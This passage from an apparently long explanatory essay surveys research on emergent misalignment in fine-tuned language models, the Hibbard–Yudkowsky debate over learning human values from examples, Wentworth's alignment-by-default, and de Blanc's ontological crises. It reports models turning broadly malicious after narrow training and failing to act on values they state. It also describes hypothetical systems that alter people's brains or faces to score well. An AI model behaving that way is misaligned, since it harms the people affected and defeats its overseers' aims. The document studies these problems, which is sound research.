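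This looks like Shepard's finding about people and animals, with the model's representation as the psychological space. But a rank correlation can't show whether the decline is exponential. The correlation also overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li and colleagues grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the scatter.

They argue that the result counts against the idea that the model adopts an evil character. When they instructed the original models to be evil, distance made no consistent difference. The average correlation was −0.08, but individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for one of the four models, Olmo, distance mattered as much under the instruction as after fine-tuning. The result is evidence against a complete and uniform change of character, but the model could still adopt a character more readily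 when a prompt resembles the examples, as the fishing trip suggests.

Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with a single character. They found the direction in the model's internal activity that went with misalignment after training on insecure code, and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. If both copies had learned the same thing, this should have made the medical copy safer. Instead, its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 4 per cent to 15 per cent. Removing the medical copy's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to about 1 per cent.

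### Format and length

How much misalignment spreads from narrow training depends partly on features unrelated to malice, such as the format of the examples. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and reformatted other training sets in similar ways. This reduced misalignment in every case, by an average of 52.5 per cent. The standard test questions are conversational, so examples written as code resemble them less. Adding a few random characters or words to the end of a question could also change the average harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100.

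*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, July 2026) raised a similar doubt about how misalignment goes away. Wang and colleagues had found that training on 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, which would make sense if a few examples of any good behaviour were enough to restore the model's helpful character.

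Rao and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples appeared to reverse the misalignment from the first round, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

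The model evidently responded to the length of the answers as well as their safety, so length was a proxy feature in the cure. The speed of a cure is therefore weak evidence for the character explanation unless the good and bad examples match in every other respect. The control doesn't explain away emergent misalignment itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced, though they studied only one model.

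### Candidates from earlier training

The strongest reason to think that the candidates come from earlier training is that the later training needs to supply so little information. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning. A series of rewards for bad advice about cars doesn't describe a villain, so if the model ends up answering like one, it must have already learned most of what a villain is like.

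Safety training doesn't cause the effect. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. This fits the idea that the relevant categories form while the model is learning to predict text.

Earlier training seems to make a model more likely to learn some concepts than others, without ruling out the less likely ones. The models that went wrong only near the sea had learned a combination that hardly any text describes, because their examples marked the condition clearly. Developers can therefore use examples to teach a model to treat cases differently, but the model can also learn to do so based on a condition they haven't noticed.

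Researchers have not settled whether the model extends a character or mostly carries over answers to prompts that it represents as similar. They could test this by training two models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text without its villains, and then fine-tuning both on insecure code. If models extend a character, misalignment should spread much less in the one trained without villains. If they mostly rely on similarity between prompts, the two should differ little, provided that removing the villains leaves the distances between their representations of prompts roughly unchanged.

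## Whether human values are a category a learner can extend

A language model that turns broadly malicious after training on insecure code must already group together many things that people consider bad. Developers would instead like to give a learner examples of what people value and have it extend that category correctly, even to situations nobody has thought of. Long before language models existed, researchers were arguing about whether this could work.

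### Learning happiness from faces

The argument began with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), he rejected controlling intelligent machines with laws, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine would look for loopholes. He wanted machines to love people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as an innate value, so that a machine's actions would be reinforced when they made people happy. Hibbard saw that a machine that aimed only to raise average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he modelled the machines' love on a mother's love for each of her children.

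Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the machine might extend "happiness" to the wrong things. In a message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in an email reply, Yudkowsky wrote that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy the learned category. Later versions of the objection replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces that fill the galaxy.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), treats this as a problem about labelled examples. Suppose a learner's training data contain three smiles labelled "in" and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled "out". Once it is far more powerful, it encounters a fourth smile, some galaxies and some molecular smiley faces. One category that fits the training labels includes the new smile but not the smiley faces, and another includes both. The correct category is the one the teacher wanted, but the learner will extend whichever one its inductive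 bias favours. If it extends the wrong one, the mistake would stay hidden for a long time, because a weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people.

### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard answered in several emails after Yudkowsky repeated the objection in a draft book chapter. In *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), he wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also make it better than people at recognising human expressions, so tiny pictures wouldn't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine that is clever enough to take over the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human one.

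Yudkowsky agrees that the machine could tell them apart, since it only has to notice that two pictures differ. But to classify them as the teacher would, it has to know what the teacher meant, and the pictures don't contain that information. He illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, about a network that the US Army trained to detect camouflaged tanks. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network learned to detect clouds. They would have thought the network just as stupid if they had wanted a cloud detector and got a tank detector.

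Hibbard's best reply, in an email of 15 June 2006, was that people constantly rely on one another to classify things in the same way, and nearly all agree about what counts as a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent learner will classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. He had already changed his design to work this way in 2004. One set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. Another would learn how to behave, and its reward would be the happiness that the first set recognised.

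In an email of 7 June 2006, Hibbard repudiated the hard-wired version and asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger one. He wanted a test case in which the machine recognises emotions as accurately as any person, keeps relearning as people change, and models what makes each person happy in the long term.

Yudkowsky thinks the revision only moves the problem from "happiness" to "agreement". A machine could fill space with things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" in whatever ways its learned category requires.

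Hibbard was right that a powerful learner would know the difference between a face and a picture of one, so the smiley faces are a poor example. But a learner can know the difference and still have the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent was skilled enough to dodge every obstacle, yet it ran past the coin. Hibbard's appeal to consensus is also strongest where people have already formed one, and a superintelligence could create situations that nobody has discussed.

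### Boundaries that depend on what people care about

Yudkowsky thinks that values are especially hard to learn from examples because they are *unnatural categories*, whose boundaries depend sensitively on what people care about. In his example, one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves the body able to breathe in a hospital bed. Both destroy an organ and leave a living body, but people call only the brain poison fatal because they care much more about brains than about kidneys.

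The forager's boundary between mushrooms also depended on values, but anyone who knew those values and the share of poisonous mushrooms could work out where to draw it. A learner can't work out the boundary of "happiness" or "harm" this way, because the values are what it is trying to learn.

New technology makes this worse. Yudkowsky imagines showing a learner pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking whether it would be murder to switch off life support for Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that divided people over her case would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures. The learner therefore couldn't recover those considerations from the labels.

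This argument is stronger than the one about smiley faces, because a smarter learner with the same labels would do no better. But it applies only to learners that have nothing except the labels. A learner that also had a detailed model of the people who provided the labels might be able to predict how those people would argue about life support once it existed.

### Asking a model of people

Hibbard later proposed something like this, after accepting a different criticism. Even a machine with exactly the right category of human smiles would have the wrong goal, since it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), he concedes that his 2001 proposal might cause machines to alter people to make them express more happiness.

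In Hibbard's new design, one system, which can't act, learns a model of the world, including the people in it. A second system then evaluates possible futures by showing each one to the modelled people and asking them to rate it from 0 to 1. Hibbard prefers this to asking people to write down their values, which he thinks they can't do accurately. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men readily gave reasons for preferring it.

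To stop the system from altering people to get better ratings, Hibbard has it ask people as they are when it starts, not as they would be in the future it is considering. In symbols, the value of a future F is

U(F) = (1/n) Σ uᵢ(F),

where uᵢ is the rating that the model of person i, as that person is now, gives to F, and n is the number of people. Suppose the system is choosing between two futures with these average ratings:

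| | Rating by the people in that future | Rating by people now |
|---|---|---|
| The system cures a disease | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The system alters people's brains so that they approve of everything | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A system that used the future ratings would alter people's brains, while one that used the present ratings would cure the disease.

This deals with the permanent smiles. It also gives the system a way to handle new borderline cases, because the modelled people can look at a molecular smiley face and say it isn't happy. The design now depends on the model of people being accurate in situations no real person has faced. The system must also treat the modelled people's answers as evidence about what to do. If it searches through enough futures, it may find one that looks good to them for the wrong reasons.

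### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth gives a reason to hope that a good model of people will represent their values in a form that a learner can identify from a few examples.

Wentworth starts with an imaginary model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model could predict everything they do, so in one sense it must contain their values. But nobody could point to the values among the simulated molecules and tell a machine to pursue them. Wentworth thinks the difficult part is pointing to the values, not learning them.

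He notes that the same is true of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees but has no simple component that stands for "tree". Yet neural networks that learn to predict pictures often do have one, such as a single unit or direction in their internal activity. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis explains this by the fact that "tree" is a good summary. "Human" should be one too, and he expects people to have values in much the same way trees have branching patterns. In 2020 he gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent human values simply.

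If human values form a natural category, labelled examples only have to pick out that category from those the model already has, much as examples do for a child learning a word.

Wentworth has since said he explained part of this badly. His main claim is that the things people value are natural abstractions, and he is unsure whether the values themselves are. A learner could have excellent concepts of a friend, a promise and a painful death without having a simple category for what people want to happen to their friends.

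### Learning the raters instead

A learner given examples labeled by people could extend either "what people value" or "what these people label as good". The second category fits the labels better because it includes the mistakes people make when labeling.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could go wrong. Suppose that pointing to human values inside the model takes 10 bits, while describing how the raters behave takes 30. Under the simplicity prior, the learner initially treats values as about a million times (2²⁰) more probable. Now suppose the raters are wrong about 1 example in 100, and always in a way that a model of the raters would predict. A learner extending values must treat these mistakes as random noise, so it predicts each label less well, by an average of −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits. After about 250 examples, containing two or three mistakes,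 the 20-bit advantage is gone, and further examples favour the raters' habits.

So careful training on more data can make the result worse. If the raters' mistakes are random, a model of the raters can't predict them, and the learner is still more likely to learn human values. Wentworth therefore hopes for data good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how the labels were produced, though he admits such data may not exist.

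Wentworth gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that training will pick out human values, assuming the model represents them simply, and about a 10 per cent chance that the whole path will work in the short term. These estimates are much less optimistic than his title. He worries most about developers keeping whichever systems seem to behave well, since this also selects systems that only look good. He and Yudkowsky both expect that labels alone will usually fail, but Wentworth thinks the learner may have already learned most of what it needs before it sees them.

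### What language models have learned

Language models have settled part of the original dispute in Hibbard's favour. They can easily explain why a galaxy full of smiley faces wouldn't be a happy one, and their general view of what matters is close to ours. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people, using a standard questionnaire about values and a large set of situations that called for a decision. The models and the people ranked values in much the same order. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did, with correlations between the models' questionnaire answers ranging from 0.85 to 1.

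That uniformity is weak evidence that they have found a real category, because they learned from similar text and had similar training afterwards.

A learner can have the right category and still not act on it. In the same study, the correlation between the values a model declared on the questionnaire and those it showed in its decisions averaged only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. People show this gap too, and a poor match between words and decisions doesn't show that either people or models lack the concept. Some of the mismatch may come from comparing a short questionnaire with detailed situations.

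Language models can depart from their stated values even when they reason about them before acting. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models state their values, reason about a situation and write what they would say in it, across 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue consistently departed from the stated values. The researchers call this "pseudo-deliberation" because the reasoning looks principled but doesn't bring the behaviour into line.

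Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code gives more direct evidence. It changed the model's behaviour on many subjects, although the 6,000 programs probably taught it nothing new about right and wrong. If the model kept its knowledge of what people value, then training can change which categories a model acts on without changing which ones it has. This could give Wentworth's view some support, because it suggests that a small set of examples can select a broad moral category. But these examples selected the wrong one, and nobody had meant them to select a moral category.

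### Goodness under strong optimisation

According to the convergent abstraction hypothesis, learners share categories because they learn under shared conditions. This gives a reason to distrust a learned category of goodness even if it seems right. The hypothesis's proponent applied it to goodness in May 2026. Some people think models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 have found something close to a general concept of good. If that concept follows a division almost any learner would find, a more powerful system could probably rely on it. But if it only suits learners trained in a particular way, it may match ours in nearly every ordinary case and diverge when a system searches hard for whatever scores highest.

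Suppose a learned category of good plans is wrong about 1 plan in 10,000, and that each of these bad plans scores higher than any good one. The chance of ending up with a bad plan depends on how many the system compares:

| Plans compared | Chance that the highest-scoring plan is bad |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% |

A tester who looked at 100 ordinary plans would have a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The figures depend on the assumption that the mistakes get the highest scores. If they were scattered among the mediocre plans, a harder search for high-scoring plans would avoid them. Adversarial examples such as the altered panda show that image classifiers make mistakes with very high scores. It is an open question whether a language model's concept of goodness has similar weak points, and the proponent doesn't claim to know.

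One response to this argument is that human moral instincts seem to be adaptations to life as an intelligent primate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. On this view, human cultures would converge on similar ideas of good, but intelligent animals that lived like ants might have different ones. This would make goodness a local category, and we might expect a language model's version to differ from ours.

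The objection is that this argument confuses moral instincts with moral concepts. Instincts affect what people are motivated to do, while concepts affect how they classify things. People understand complete selfishness and complete altruism, even though they are not completely selfish or altruistic themselves. A learner without primate instincts could therefore still acquire our concept of good, especially from text where people discuss it at length.

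This seems right, and it leaves the natural version of goodness possible. It doesn't make such a learner safer, though, because someone who understands altruism perfectly may not want to practise it. The objection is also weaker for borderline cases. If people settle a new moral question partly by how they feel about it, a learner that lacks those feelings needs an accurate model of them to extend the concept as people would.

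### When the model of the world changes

A powerful learner may replace its model of the world as well as meet new cases within it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a student paper, distinguishes changing one's mind about whether a particular dog exists from ceasing to believe in dogs as a category, or radically changing one's view of what dogs are. If engineers have defined a machine's goal in terms of human beings and its new model lacks that category, it is unclear what the goal requires.

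de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, from "ontology", his word for the model an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. Imagine a machine that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may not mention atoms at all. The programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's own inputs, such as a reward signal. But de Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for what they want to happen in the world.

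His solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. The translation φ gives each new state s a probability φ(o | s) of corresponding to each old state o. The new state's value is then the average of the old values, weighted by these probabilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o).

To find φ, a program looks for translations in both directions that let each model stand in for the other. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back. The translated prediction should match the new model's direct prediction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. When the correct result is certain, the error is −log q, where q is the probability that the translated prediction gave to that result. The program tries to minimise the total error over all states and actions, in both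 directions.

### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The method matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. If it matched the new right end with a middle square of the old corridor, the old model would assign zero probability to seeing the right end, and the error would be infinite. New square 2 matches old square 2 rather than old square 3, because one step left from either square 2 leads to the left end. Similarly, new square 4 matches old square 3, because one step right from either leads to the right end.

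That leaves new square 3, in the middle. A step left from it should lead to new square 2, and a step right to new square 4. Matching it to old square 3 gives the correct result for a step left, but a step right wrongly leads to the end. Matching it to old square 2 gives the correct result for a step right, but a step left wrongly leads to the other end. Let p be the probability that φ gives to old square 2. The chance of a correct prediction is then proportional to p for a step right and to 1 − p for a step left. Together, the two errors come to −log p − log(1 − p) plus a constant, which is smallest when p is one half. The errors in the other direction are also symmetrical. In de Blanc's best run, the program gave 0.503 to old square 2 and 0.496 to old square 3.

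The same translation works for other goals in the old corridor:

| Old goal | New square 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end (de Blanc's example) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand on the third square | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stand on either middle square | 0 | 1 | about 1 | 1 | 0 |

His own goal stays the same, as most people would expect. The second row is less satisfactory. The third square from the left was also the square next to the right end in the old corridor, but these are different squares in the new one. The method gives the full score to the square next to the end and half that score to the third from the left, but the programmer may have wanted the agent on the third square from the left because there is a heater there. The old goal recorded only how good each square was, not why, so it fits both categories, just as the blue eggs fitted both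 shape and colour.

The half marks are also hard to interpret. The agent may know for certain that it is on the middle square, so they don't represent uncertainty about its location. Suppose old square 2 was worth 1 and old square 3 was worth −1. The middle square is then worth about zero, and the agent will treat it as neutral only because the method did not determine whether it was good or bad.

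Even for this corridor, the program found several different translations when started from random guesses, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. He describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Natural latents don't guarantee a translation here either, because their guarantee covers models that make the same predictions, and these two differ on how many steps it takes to cross the corridor.

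De Blanc also suggests treating the old and new models as one large model in which only some states have values, and having the agent extend those values to the rest. This turns the crisis back into the problem of extending a category from examples. He adds that people face such crises too, and that it would help to know how they resolve them. The invention of life support was arguably one. Breathing and a working brain had nearly always gone together, but life support could keep a person breathing after the brain had stopped working, so people had to decide which mattered for being alive.

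### Evidence that would move each side

Current language models are a poor test of Wentworth's claim that learning to predict people is enough to learn their values, because the models were trained on billions of words in which people say what they value. Researchers could train a model on records of what people do and on text without moral discussion, then count how many labelled examples it needs to tell outcomes people want from those they don't. If a few dozen were enough, Yudkowsky's claim that values are too unnatural to learn from examples would look much weaker. If the model needed many thousands and still failed on unusual cases, Wentworth would have to lower his estimate.

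New moral questions would test Hibbard's appeal to consensus. Researchers could record a model's answer to a question that first arose after its training data ended, wait for people to debate the question, and compare the answer with any consensus they reach. Agreement on older questions is weaker evidence, since the model could have memorised the consensus.

Researchers could test the worry about strong optimisation by having a program search for the outcomes that a learned category of goodness rates most highly, then showing them to people and repeating the process with a harder search each time. If the outcomes became strange, and models with different designs favoured different strange outcomes, this would be good evidence that the category is fragile. If the outcomes continued to look good, this would be some evidence against fragility, but a hard enough search could also find outcomes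 that only look good to the people judging them.
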